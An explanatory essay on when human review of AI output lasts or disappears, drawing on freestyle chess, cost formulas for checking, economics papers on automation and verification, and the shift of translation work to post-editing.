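# When human review of AI work lasts, when it disappears, and what that means for oversight

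## What a human-in-the-loop stage is and how it can end

When artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a kind of work, people often stay on to check, correct or approve what it produces. Translators correct machine translations, programmers read code that an AI system has written, and radiologists look at scans that software has already analysed. Engineers call this arrangement "human in the loop". It lasts in some kinds of work, and in others it is a short step towards full automation. Several laws on AI and many proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe depend on oversight, which means that people can notice what a system does, judge it, and stop or change it. They therefore assume that people will still have a role in the work and will still be able to catch mistakes.

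A human-in-the-loop stage is a point in a workflow where a person must act on AI output before the work goes on. If a person can look at the output but the work continues either way, the workflow has no such stage.

### One letter under five arrangements

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft the letters in which it tells customers whether it will pay their claims. One customer has claimed €900 for water damage.

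In a review stage, a person examines each AI output and can correct or reject it. For example, a claims handler compares the AI's draft letter with the policy and the plumber's invoice, changes the sum if it is wrong, and sends the letter. An approval stage requires less work, because the person, such as a team leader, can accept or refuse the finished letter but does not rewrite it. In both cases, the letter is not sent until a person acts.

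In exception handling, a person sees only the cases that the system or a customer refers to them. The insurer might have the system hold back every claim above €10,000 and every draft that the software gives a low confidence score. The €900 letter meets neither condition, so it goes straight out, and a handler reads it only if the customer objects. Only the letters that the system holds back still pass through a human-in-the-loop stage.

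In a spot check, a person examines a sample of outputs, usually after they have been used. An auditor draws 50 of last month's letters and may find that the system misreads a clause about burst pipes. The insurer can then repair the fault, but the affected customers have had their letters for weeks. Monitoring is further removed from individual outputs. Nobody reads the letters, but an analyst watches overall figures such as the refusal rate, the average payout and the number of complaints, and can halt the system if one of them jumps. Those figures may reveal a fault that affects thousands of letters, but they will not reveal an error in just one letter.

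Most firms would combine several of these, with review for large claims, say, and spot checks for the rest.

### Four outcomes, and why a headcount cannot separate two of them

An insurer's review stage can last, with handlers reading every letter as carefully in the tenth year as in the first. It can shrink to fewer cases, so that review becomes exception handling. It can become nominal, meaning that a person signs off outputs without examining them well enough to catch errors. Or the insurer can remove it, perhaps because reading a letter costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and keep only spot checks or monitoring.

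Shrinking and becoming nominal are very different events, but they can look the same in employment figures. The number of reviewers a firm needs is roughly

reviewers = (outputs × share that a person sees × hours per output) ÷ hours per reviewer.

Some invented figures illustrate the difficulty. The insurer sends 6,000 letters a month, each letter takes 20 minutes to read carefully, and each handler has 100 hours a month for reading. Full review then takes 2,000 hours, or 20 handlers. If the system passes only one letter in ten to handlers, and they still spend 20 minutes on each, the work falls to 200 hours, or two handlers. It falls by the same amount if handlers still sign all 6,000 letters but spend only two minutes on each.

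The two arrangements stop different numbers of mistakes. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 letters state a wrong sum, and careful handlers have a detection rate (the share of AI errors that a reviewer catches) of 75 percent. If the system is good at picking out doubtful cases and passes on 96 of the 120 faulty letters, two careful handlers catch 72. If two hurried handlers with a detection rate of 10 percent sign everything, they catch 12. But shrinking can also stop fewer mistakes than signing everything. If the system chose its exceptions no better than at random, it would pass on about 12 of the faulty letters, and the careful handlers would catch only about nine.

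A constant headcount is just as hard to interpret. If cheaper letters brought the insurer ten times as much business, all 20 handlers could keep their jobs while the share of letters they see, or the time they spend on each, fell by 90%. To tell whether review has declined, one needs to know how many outputs people open, how long they spend on each, and what share of errors they catch, which a firm can estimate by planting known errors. Few employment statistics include these measures, and where the law requires a human signature, every letter will have one whether or not review has declined.

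### The hybrid period

A person can have a place in the workflow without improving the result. The hybrid period is when people working with AI do a kind of work better than either does alone. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), calls it the "cyborg period". In Kulveit's scheme, a field begins in a human period, when people outperform AI. It enters the cyborg period when teams of people and AI outperform either alone, and an AI period when AI alone does about as well as any team. The timing varies by field. Some fields may never reach the last period, and others may pass through the middle one quickly or skip it.

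The hybrid period can also be defined by how best to split a fixed budget for a task between human labour and AI. During this period, the best split gives some money to both. The period ends when the last euro spent on human labour would have achieved more if spent on additional computing.

A human-in-the-loop stage can end before or after the hybrid period does. An insurer may keep handlers after they stop improving the letters, because a regulator or a customer wants a person there. It may also dismiss handlers who still catch errors, because those errors cost it little. Much of the confusion about how long people will stay "in the loop" comes from treating these two endings as one.

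### Chess from 1998 to the present

Chess has gone through most of this sequence, and the results are on record. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In June 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each used a chess program, or "engine", and they drew 3–3. Kasparov called this "advanced chess". Freestyle chess, which followed in 2004, let a team use any engines, hardware and human advisers it could find. Players call a team of human and engine a "centaur".

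The León match could not show that centaurs were better than engines, since no engine played there alone. A prize tournament in 2005 had centaurs play engines, with an hour per player for each game and 15 extra seconds per move. ChessBase, whose server the teams played on, reported in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that titled players working with computers held six of the eight quarter-final places. Two versions of Hydra, a chess computer with far more powerful hardware, had already been eliminated. The only engine in the quarter-finals without human help, Dieb Fritz, lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker machine. In one of their games, the engine's 17th move was a pawn advance that shut in its own bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until that bishop was nearly all the engine had left, and won. The commentator thought that if Kosyrev's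 side had foreseen this ending at move 17, the foresight must have come from him and not his computer.

ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in existence, but within days the final made that look too simple. ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with modest ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and four engines, and beat a team of two much stronger players, also with computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. The amateurs can hardly have won through superior chess knowledge, so presumably they got more out of the engines than other people did.

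The advantage had narrowed by June 2007. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that an engine playing alone on 32 processors came first among 112 entrants in the main stage of that month's tournament, and that engines without human help took five of the ten places in the final. About half of all entrants had let their engines play unattended, so five places in ten is what one would expect if human help made no difference, and is only limited evidence of a turning point. Vasik Rajlich, the author of the engine Rybka, then won the final with a human-engine entry. Even so, human help making no difference would be a large change from 2005, when games were played at the same speed. The organisers were already considering slower games, mainly because these might give the humans a better chance.

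Tournament results depend on hardware, luck and dropped connections, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate moves from the freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and from engine-only games of the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's first choice, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'. Many of the engine-only games allowed more time per move than the freestyle games, which would favour the engines. The results are therefore consistent with a real but modest human contribution up to 2008.

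The economist Tyler Cowen listed four ways a person could help a chess engine in *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The person could steer the engine away from unpromising lines, manage its time, prepare opening traps for an opponent's engine, and notice where two engines disagreed and have them look deeper there. Cowen expected the first three to matter less as engines grew stronger. Noticing disagreements would remain useful for longer, although the person would have to search further to find them and would have less basis for deciding which engine to trust.

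People need time to improve on a chess engine's moves, so the date at which they stopped helping depends on the time allowed. Players whose forum discussion Cowen summarised thought that around 2008 the best human-engine teams still beat engines alone at ninety minutes per game. By 2013 some of them believed that this advantage had disappeared, and that human intervention at that speed added only noise or even did harm. In games of thirty or sixty seconds, the advantage had disappeared some time earlier. They thought a person still added something when given a day for each move.

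In 2017 an engine won an open freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that year that the right operator with an engine could still outperform the top machines. There was little later competition to settle the question. *Nothing to Check*, an investor's newsletter and not a strong source on chess, dates the last major human-plus-engine tournaments to 2018 and puts the length of the era at roughly twenty years, counting from León. Only eight years passed between the 2005 tournament and the doubts of 2013.

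The remaining dispute concerns correspondence chess, in which players have days for a move. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, calls chess engines "ultrahuman", a stage beyond superhuman at which no person can improve the machine's results. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which includes an interview with the American player Wolff Morrow, rejects the idea that the engine does all the work and points to opening research that human and engine carry out together. It is hard to say who is right, partly because so many top-level games now end in draws that the results give little evidence of what either partner adds. The answer also depends on what the human-engine pair is compared with. A person who can always play the engine's move need never do worse than the engine, provided that person knows when not to override it, and may do slightly better. If extra hardware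 would give the same improvement, the human contribution is negligible for most practical purposes.

### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

In chess, everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the result arrives within hours, so players could argue from evidence about when the human had stopped helping. An insurer has no comparable measure for its letters. It could keep handlers long after they had stopped improving the letters, or let them go too early, and not find out for years.

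The board also contains everything there is to know about a position. A claims handler may know that a certain plumber pads invoices, or may call the customer and learn that the pipe burst twice, and better reasoning won't give the software facts that are missing from the file. This favours a longer hybrid period than in chess. Liability favours a longer human-in-the-loop stage too, because an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may want a person who can answer for the decision. Some customers may also prefer to deal with a human. Neither of these last two factors applies to a chess engine.

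Other differences work against the human. The blog post *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) rejects chess as a guide to whether AI will remain a tool because of opportunity costs, the value of whatever one gives up by using time or money in a particular way. A freestyle player who spent an hour improving on the engine gave up an hour of leisure, whereas a handler who spends an hour on one letter leaves others unread or delays them, and a competitor may skip the reading altogether. The essay *chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence* makes a similar argument about programming. Understanding complex work takes time even when the explanation is good, and people who take that time are at a competitive disadvantage. The essay therefore predicts that programmers who sift large amounts of generated code quickly, by something like statistical methods, will do better than those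 who understand it deeply.

### A brief phase or a long one

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast in February 2026 that software engineers and AI were in a "centaur phase" which might be "very brief". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he took chess as the precedent. A human checking an engine's moves could once beat any human or engine alone, but engines later became better than that pairing. Richard Marmorstein, who writes about software, argued the opposite in May 2026 and expects the phase to last a long time in software engineering.

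The chess record supports Amodei on the direction of change but is less helpful on the speed. By the dates above, the phase lasted between eight and twenty years, which few people would call very brief. It would be short in software only if AI now improves at programming much faster than engines improved at chess. The successful centaurs of 2005 also did more than check moves. They chose which engines to consult and what to have them examine. A programmer who directs several AI systems resembles them more closely than one who reads and approves finished code, and these two jobs could end at different times.

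Driving offers some support for the view that this stage lasts longer. *Nothing to Check* notes that more than ten years after Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015, supervised driving was still the dominant form of automation on the road, while Waymo ran cars without a supervising driver in a handful of cities. But a driver is in the car anyway, so supervision adds little to the cost of the trip. An employer has to pay for the hours a person spends improving on the machine's work, and in chess the number of hours needed to make an improvement rose every year.

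## When checking costs more than it saves

An employer will keep paying for those hours only while they save more than they cost. A short formula shows when they do, and why a firm may drop a check that was worth having.

### The value of one check

Suppose an AI system gets a share p of its outputs wrong. A reviewer catches a share d of these errors (the detection rate), and each error that gets through causes a loss L. Reviewing an output therefore saves p·d·L on average. Reviewers also make wrong corrections, changes that make a good output worse. If they do this to a share f of the good outputs, and lose H each time, the average damage is (1 − p)·f·H. The firm also pays the checking cost, c, whether or not the reviewer finds anything. So

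value of reviewing one output = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·H − c.

Review pays when this value is above zero, which means that the error rate p has to be higher than

(c + f·H) ÷ (d·L + f·H).

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each output, c is $2. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors and never makes a wrong correction, and each missed error costs $50. Review then saves money only if more than 5% of outputs are wrong. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of the good outputs, at $50 each, the threshold rises to about 6.2%. If a missed error then costs $500 while a spoiled output still costs $50, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. A system that is wrong 4% of the time may therefore not be worth checking, while a much more accurate one doing riskier work is.

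*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads data from financial documents. Reviewing a field is worthwhile when the chance that it is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review. The two rules are identical if a wrong correction costs as much as a missed error and r includes both. A firm should therefore not use a single confidence threshold for every field, since a wrong payment amount may cost far more than a misspelt street name.

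A 1% rate of wrong corrections matters more than it suggests, because it applies to every good output, and most outputs are good. Among 10,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, the reviewer in the example catches 160 errors and introduces 98. Leaving f out of the calculation would also reward reviewers for rejecting good outputs. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, if false alarms carried no penalty, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything.

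The detection rate depends on both noticing an error and fixing it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food-benefit programme, separates the two. AI flagged doubtful payments and people corrected them, each succeeding 80% of the time. Lowering the flagging rate to 60% had almost the same effect as lowering the correction rate to 60%. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the error target whichever rate was lower. When ordinary review continued alongside, 25 met it with the weaker flagging and 24 with the weaker correction, and failed corrections still took up reviewers' time.

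The checking cost varies most from one kind of work to another. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, argues that AI saves money even under full review when checking is much cheaper than producing the work, as when software copies fields from a form, but not when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision oneself. The insurer's letters are closer to the second case. Twenty minutes of careful reading at $60 an hour costs $20, and if a faulty letter costs the insurer only $50, reading saves money only when at least half the letters are faulty.

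Firms can also save a lot of time by skipping the check. OpenAI said that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that if an expert reviews every output, the review time alone limits the speed-up to 3.6 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

### How long to look, and when to stop

A longer review takes more time and catches more errors, so c and d rise together. Lijo uses a result from search theory to work out how long a reviewer should spend. In the example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. Repairing it takes ten minutes, while an error that escapes adds ten hours of work later. Checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

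Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes for a system that is wrong 10% of the time and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, about 0.85% of outputs go out with an error, because the reviewer spends less time checking the more accurate system. Accuracy improves only once the system is good enough for checking to stop. Lijo found that the rate of escaped errors drifts under other assumptions about how quickly reviewers find errors.

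A firm also has to find out the error rate before it can safely stop checking. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.85%, it would need 352 audited outputs in a row without an error. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.4% would pass this test only about one time in four. At $2 each, 352 audits cost about $700, which a firm with a large volume of similar outputs can easily afford. If each audit takes a specialist a whole day, all 352 take more than a year of working time, and the firm may have to start again when a new version of the AI system comes out.

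Guessing the error rate is easier but can go badly wrong. In Lijo's example, suppose the error rate is above 8.5% and the reviewer believes it is a tenth of that. The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once later repairs are counted. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When given a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. The test used one model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people.

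### When someone else bears the loss

A firm deciding whether to pay for a check will count only the losses it expects to bear. Suppose an error does $500 of harm, with $50 falling on the firm and the rest on its customers or other people. With the other figures as before, including the 1% of wrong corrections, checking pays for the firm only above an error rate of 6.2%, but it pays for society as a whole above 0.6%. Between those rates, the firm saves money by dropping a check that is worth keeping for society as a whole.

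At an error rate of 2%, each check costs the firm $1.69 more than it saves, but it saves society, including the firm, $5.51 more than it costs. A firm with 6,000 outputs a month would gain about $10,000 a month by ending review, so it could do so without anyone there being careless, even though society would be about $33,000 a month worse off.

If AI keeps improving, the conflict is temporary. Suppose the error rate starts at 16% and halves every year. The firm ends review after two years, when the rate is 4%, but society would want review to continue for three more years, until the rate is 0.5%. This three-year gap lengthens if the firm starts giving the system work in which errors do more harm, and shortens if liability, insurance premiums or lost customers make the firm bear more of the loss.

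### The rising price of accuracy

So far the error rate has been a given, but a firm can also pay to lower it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a March paper by researchers at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and IBM, models how far a firm should go. In the model, the firm chooses the level of AI accuracy that minimises the total cost of building and running the AI and employing the people still needed. If matching human accuracy is too expensive, the firm settles for a less accurate AI and people do the rest of the work, which is called partial automation.

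To estimate what accuracy costs, they trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings, varying the amount of data, the model size and the number of possible answers. The returns diminished quickly. By their estimates, a small system replaces 80% of the human labour in a task with two possible answers, such as whether a product has a defect. Four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times as large raise that share only to 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same expansion raises it from 35% to 75%.

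These shares depend on how much uncertainty the AI removes. A biologist identifying an animal might start with 500 possible species. An AI that narrows them down to a few has removed most of the uncertainty, and the biologist chooses among those that remain. The share of labour saved is the uncertainty the AI removes, divided by the uncertainty a person working alone would have removed.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy. They surveyed 3,778 people who knew the jobs, and required the AI to match workers' usual error rate. Each system had a fixed cost of about $3.5 million over five years. If every firm has to build its own systems, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome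 in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

However, their results change a lot when firms share a system and split its fixed cost. If the firms in each narrow industry group share one, automation becomes worthwhile for 96.7% of the pay. If the whole economy shares one, the figure is 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation. Li and colleagues treat the economy-wide case as an upper bound, and a firm may well have to spend money fitting a shared system to its own work. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell the same language models to any customer and charge by use, which looks more like sharing a system than each firm building its own. The paper's evidence for lasting partial automation is therefore weakest for the kind of AI that most firms now buy.

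The people who remain in this model finish what the AI has left undecided, and nobody reviews what it has completed. Li and colleagues treat AI and human labour as perfect substitutes, count no benefit from exceeding human accuracy, and leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work. In their model, people have nothing left to do once the AI is as accurate as a typical worker. By the review formula, however, a $2 check by a second person is still worth the money if the AI and the worker both make errors in 2% of cases and a missed error costs $500.

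### Cheap production and expensive checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu are much less confident that people will keep a useful role as artificial general intelligence approaches. They call the current human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it.

In this model, the cost to automate a task is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. The cost to verify it is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code does not compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. More experienced experts can judge sooner but also charge more, so each check becomes more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

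A firm automates a task when automation costs less than the wage, and it can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its checking budget. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people can verify it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody verifies it |
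| **Cheaper to employ people** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can verify | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that others cannot readily verify |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. In the simplest version of the model, the share of tasks worth automating is proportional to computing power. If that share is 30% today, doubling computing power raises it to 60%, and doubling it again raises it to 100%. Moving a task from the right-hand column to the left takes more experienced checkers, faster feedback or a larger budget; computing power alone is not enough. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work where people gain it, so the Runaway Risk Zone grows as computing power increases.

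A firm may still choose to operate in that zone, because it saves the wage and bears only part of the damage. Under the review formula, if reviewers make no wrong corrections, a firm will pay at most p·d·L for a check, counting only its own share of L. As that share approaches zero, so does the amount the firm will pay. Using AI without checking its work is then rational for the firm even when it is harmful overall.

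Catalini and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not estimate their curves from data. The widening gap follows almost directly from their assumption that computing power keeps growing while human experience cannot keep up. They also assume that the cost of verification is proportional to the wait for the outcome, because the checker remains responsible until then. That seems too pessimistic for work whose quality an expert can judge from intermediate evidence. A firm can also spend less on checking because the AI now makes few errors, so unchecked use is not in itself a sign of trouble.

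If AI can do the checking, the cost of checking would also fall as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker will tend to have the same blind spots as the AI it checks, and they assume the resulting penalty is large. If firms can build checkers whose errors are mostly independent, the case for a growing Runaway Risk Zone becomes much weaker.

### What data would separate the two accounts

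The papers differ mainly in what they treat as expensive. Li and colleagues focus on the expense of making the AI accurate enough, and assume that a firm knows how accurate its AI is. In Catalini and colleagues' paper, the expensive part is finding out whether the output is good. Both allow for a large fall in human work once many firms share a capable system, so employment figures alone could not show which is right.

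Measuring human hours and errors on the same task over several years would be more informative. If partial automation lasts, human hours per output should level off above zero, and independent audits should find about as many errors as people used to make. If Catalini and colleagues are right, hours should keep falling and audits should find more harmful errors, especially where it takes years to learn whether the work was right. If hours fell to almost nothing and errors stayed rare, that would fit the shared-system case in Li and colleagues' own results.

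Liability offers another test. If Catalini and colleagues are right, then among firms that do the same work with the same AI, those that bear less of the harm should check less. Li and colleagues' model does not include liability, so it gives no reason to expect this difference. A legal change that reached some firms before others would provide a good comparison.

Someone would also need to update the estimated cost of accuracy. Li and colleagues ran their survey in 2023, and the largest image model they trained had about 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the general-purpose systems now on sale. If those systems reach human accuracy on a new task with little extra training, many firms may already be past the steep part of the cost curve.

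## Translation, from post-editing to unreviewed output

Clients usually pay for translation by the word, so when a machine takes over part of the job, the change soon shows in the price. Translation also has a longer record of automation than most work that AI now does, because Google Translate became popular around 2010.

### One manual under four arrangements

Suppose a manufacturer wants the 1,000-word manual for its pressure cooker translated into Czech. The manual includes an instruction to keep the lid shut until the pressure has dropped, and a user could be scalded if that instruction is translated badly.

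In human translation, a translator writes the Czech text from scratch and decides on every sentence. The manufacturer pays for the whole job, usually through an agency, and perhaps for a second linguist to revise it. If the warning is mistranslated, the translator may lose a client.

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. For example, a translation agency runs a manual through its software and sends the draft to a freelancer. The freelancer can still change any sentence but earns a lower rate, because the agency is paying only for corrections. The freelancer can also still lose a client over a missed error, but has less time to find it.

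With automatic quality routing, software scores each translated sentence and sends only the low-scoring ones to a person. Whoever sets the threshold decides which sentences a linguist sees, and the linguist is paid only for those. If a mistranslated Czech warning gets a high score, it goes to print before anyone who knows Czech has read it.

The manufacturer can also publish the machine translation without review. It makes that decision once for all its manuals, pays only for the software, and learns of errors only if customers report them. A customer scalded because of an error may sue, but if the error only ruins a stew, the customer bears the loss.

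A paper in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation (2026) proposes a scoring method in which several language models judge a translation. A logistic regression then combines their verdicts into a probability that the translation is publishable. A publishable translation has no major or critical errors, which would require post-editing before release.

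Routing can make human review worth paying for where full review is not. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences have a serious error, and the software sends 2,000 sentences to a person, including 180 of the faulty ones. The figures used earlier for the review formula still apply, so a check costs $2, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and spoils 1% of good sentences, and each bad sentence that goes out costs $50.

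| | Value of review, after its cost | Bad sentences published |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 200 |
| Review of every sentence | −$16,900 | 138 |
| Review of the 2,000 flagged sentences | +$2,290 | 74 |

Sending the reviewer only the flagged sentences produces a better translation here than full review, because the reviewer has fewer good sentences to spoil. But this depends on how well the scores identify bad sentences. If the software flagged sentences at random, reviewing them would lose about $3,400. A language model that judges another model's translation may misread the same idioms that the translating model did.

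Small agencies, at least, seem to make little use of such tools. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) covered 179 language companies, most of them small. Only 16% of the companies used quality evaluation tools, down from 28% a year earlier.

### Why better drafts buy less checking

Agencies can pay post-editors by the word, by the hour, or by edit distance, which measures how much of the draft the post-editor changes. Pay by edit distance falls as soon as drafts need less editing. Per-word rates fall more slowly, as agencies notice that their drafts need less work and offer less for the next job.

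The effort of checking does not fall in the same way. A post-editor has to compare a correct sentence with the original as carefully as an incorrect one. Under a pure edit-distance scheme, someone who read the whole manual and found nothing to correct would earn nothing, and would therefore have a reason to make unnecessary changes. Hourly pay avoids this problem, but *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) cites a focus-group study in which UK language companies considered hourly and edit-distance rates the least useful methods.

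Pay cuts can be large. In the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026), a Czech subtitler said that one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator said that agencies had halved their word rates for legal, financial and academic texts. A third called thorough post-editing "two or three times harder" than translating, because the translator has to examine both texts at once.

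The rate sets a limit on how long a post-editor can look:

time per unit of text = rate per unit ÷ hourly income the post-editor needs.

A subtitler who needs to earn $50 an hour can spend six minutes on each minute of video at the old rate, but only 108 seconds at the new one. Watching the video once takes 60 of those seconds.

Machine drafts save time, and a 2024 trial gives a rough measure of how much they saved then. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators on two freelance websites to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Some worked without AI, and the rest each had one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded every text on a seven-point scale, and an average grade of six or more earned a $2 bonus. Tasks took an average of 414 seconds with a model and 601 without, a 31% reduction. The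 average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71 with a model, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points.

If a time saving of 31% carried over to agency work, a translator whose rate fell by half would earn 27% less per hour, and one whose rate fell from $5 to $1.50 would earn 56% less. Newer models presumably save more time, but to keep the same hourly income, the first translator would have to work twice as fast and the second more than three times as fast. Merali's participants also had a bonus for quality, which an ordinary word rate does not include.

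The larger models helped slow translators most. A tenfold increase in computing power cut translation time by 21.1% for those who had been slower than the median on a first task without AI, and by 4.9% for the others. Merali calls the two groups low-skilled and high-skilled, although some of the slow translators may simply have been thorough. If the difference reflects skill, it makes experienced translators easier to replace. Many of the experienced translators who spoke to the Financial Times refuse post-editing work, and less experienced people are taking it on.

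A shorter check is not always worse, because in Lijo's calculation the best checking time also falls as the output improves. But an agency has to know its error rate to get this right, and a flat rate per word pays for the same few minutes on a safety warning as on a recipe of the same length. *Are Translators Necessary?*, an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association, describes translators under pressure to let "good-enough" wording pass. The agencies worried about the result, but they looked for better AI instead of giving translators more freedom. This is testimony from people in the trade. To confirm it, someone would have to plant errors in drafts and compare how many of them post-editors catch at different rates of pay.

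### How much post-editing is left

Merali's trial had no group with unedited model translations, so it could not show whether the translators improved on them. The Financial Times has since reported that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with the machine's output.

The clearest figures come from China. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), a report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, cites an industry study of how companies deliver translations. Technology alone handles nearly 30% of tasks, and about 40% go through machine translation and post-editing. The remaining 30% or so presumably involve more human work.

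In apparent contrast, Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that 90–98% of respondents who used machine translation or language models did some post-editing. But that group would include a company that post-edits a tenth of its output and publishes the rest unread. Surveys of the language industry also miss texts that a manufacturer translates with a chatbot without sending them to an agency. The Chinese figures count tasks, so they better measure how much text goes unreviewed.

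Machine translation is now part of about half of all professional projects in Europe, according to ELIS Research. Freelancers introduce it, as do agencies and other clients. The share of freelancers' projects that arrive already machine-translated stayed at 24%, while the share of freelancers who use machine translation on their own initiative rose from 58% to 69%. Freelancers who do this at the full translation rate keep the time saved, but an agency that sends them a machine-translated draft can take the saving by paying a lower rate.

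Translation rates in China have also fallen. *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) based on interviews with four translators, reports that high-end written work paid 350–500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017. The usual price is now 150–200 yuan or less, and some offers are as low as 30–40. Agencies increasingly send out AI drafts for people to proofread, which pays less but still takes a lot of work.

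The evidence on pay and job satisfaction is mixed. Girletti and Lefer found falling rates and shrinking workloads among freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland, but they also cite a 2024 survey of 600 people in which about 70% reported stable or rising rates. The *Translators' work-related quality of life survey report 2025* found that translators who did more post-editing enjoyed it more, but felt less fairly paid and had less control over their work.

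Large institutions may be protecting their own staff while sending less work out. In the ELIS Research survey, language departments in international public agencies reported no significant staff cuts but less outsourcing than a year earlier. Few such agencies took part, so this is only suggestive. *AI Translation Tools Disrupt Human Translators' Livelihoods as Work Dries Up*, myk-e's summary of a press report, describes a case that fits this pattern, in which the translator Timothy McKeon lost 70% of his income when work from EU institutions dried up.

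### Fewer translators, or fewer than there would have been

Machine translation was reducing translators' employment before language models arrived. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, found that translator employment declined in US areas where more people adopted Google Translate. The full study covers 695 local labour markets after 2010, when Google released the service as an app. Because areas that adopted it quickly may have differed in other ways, Frey and Llanos-Paredes also used an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption of the app but should affect translators' jobs only through that adoption, and the result held. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports their estimate as about 28,000 fewer positions because of slower job growth.

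That can be true even if the profession was not shrinking at the time. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) used job advertisements and found that translation apps had not reduced openings for language professionals. Employers can keep advertising jobs while hiring fewer people than they would have without the apps.

More recently, the number of translators has fallen. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wage is consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time. These figures leave out freelancers, who have probably fared worse. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The US figures also include interpreters, who may have lost work during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to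 AI.

In Europe, 23% of the freelancers in the ELIS Research survey were considering leaving the profession. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited about 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question about leaving, 29.4% were considering it because of AI and 52.8% were not. Because so few people replied, these Quebec figures may mostly reflect those with strong feelings about AI.

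As with the insurer's claims handlers, a fall in numbers does not show how carefully the remaining translators check.

### Where human translators remain

People still translate or check sworn documents, court proceedings, medical material and literature. This could be because errors do great harm, the law requires a person, or readers can tell human translation from machine translation.

The law is enough to explain why humans still sign off on sworn translations. A sworn translator certifies that the translation of, say, a birth certificate is faithful, and the office that receives it may accept only a certified version. This preserves the need for a translator's signature more than the need for a human to do the translating, since the stamp looks the same whether the translator started from a blank page or a machine draft. A professional title alone offers translators much less protection.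 About 92% of the respondents who gave Bowker and Rodrigues their details were certified translators, yet respondents generally reported a shift towards post-editing, and many had lost work.

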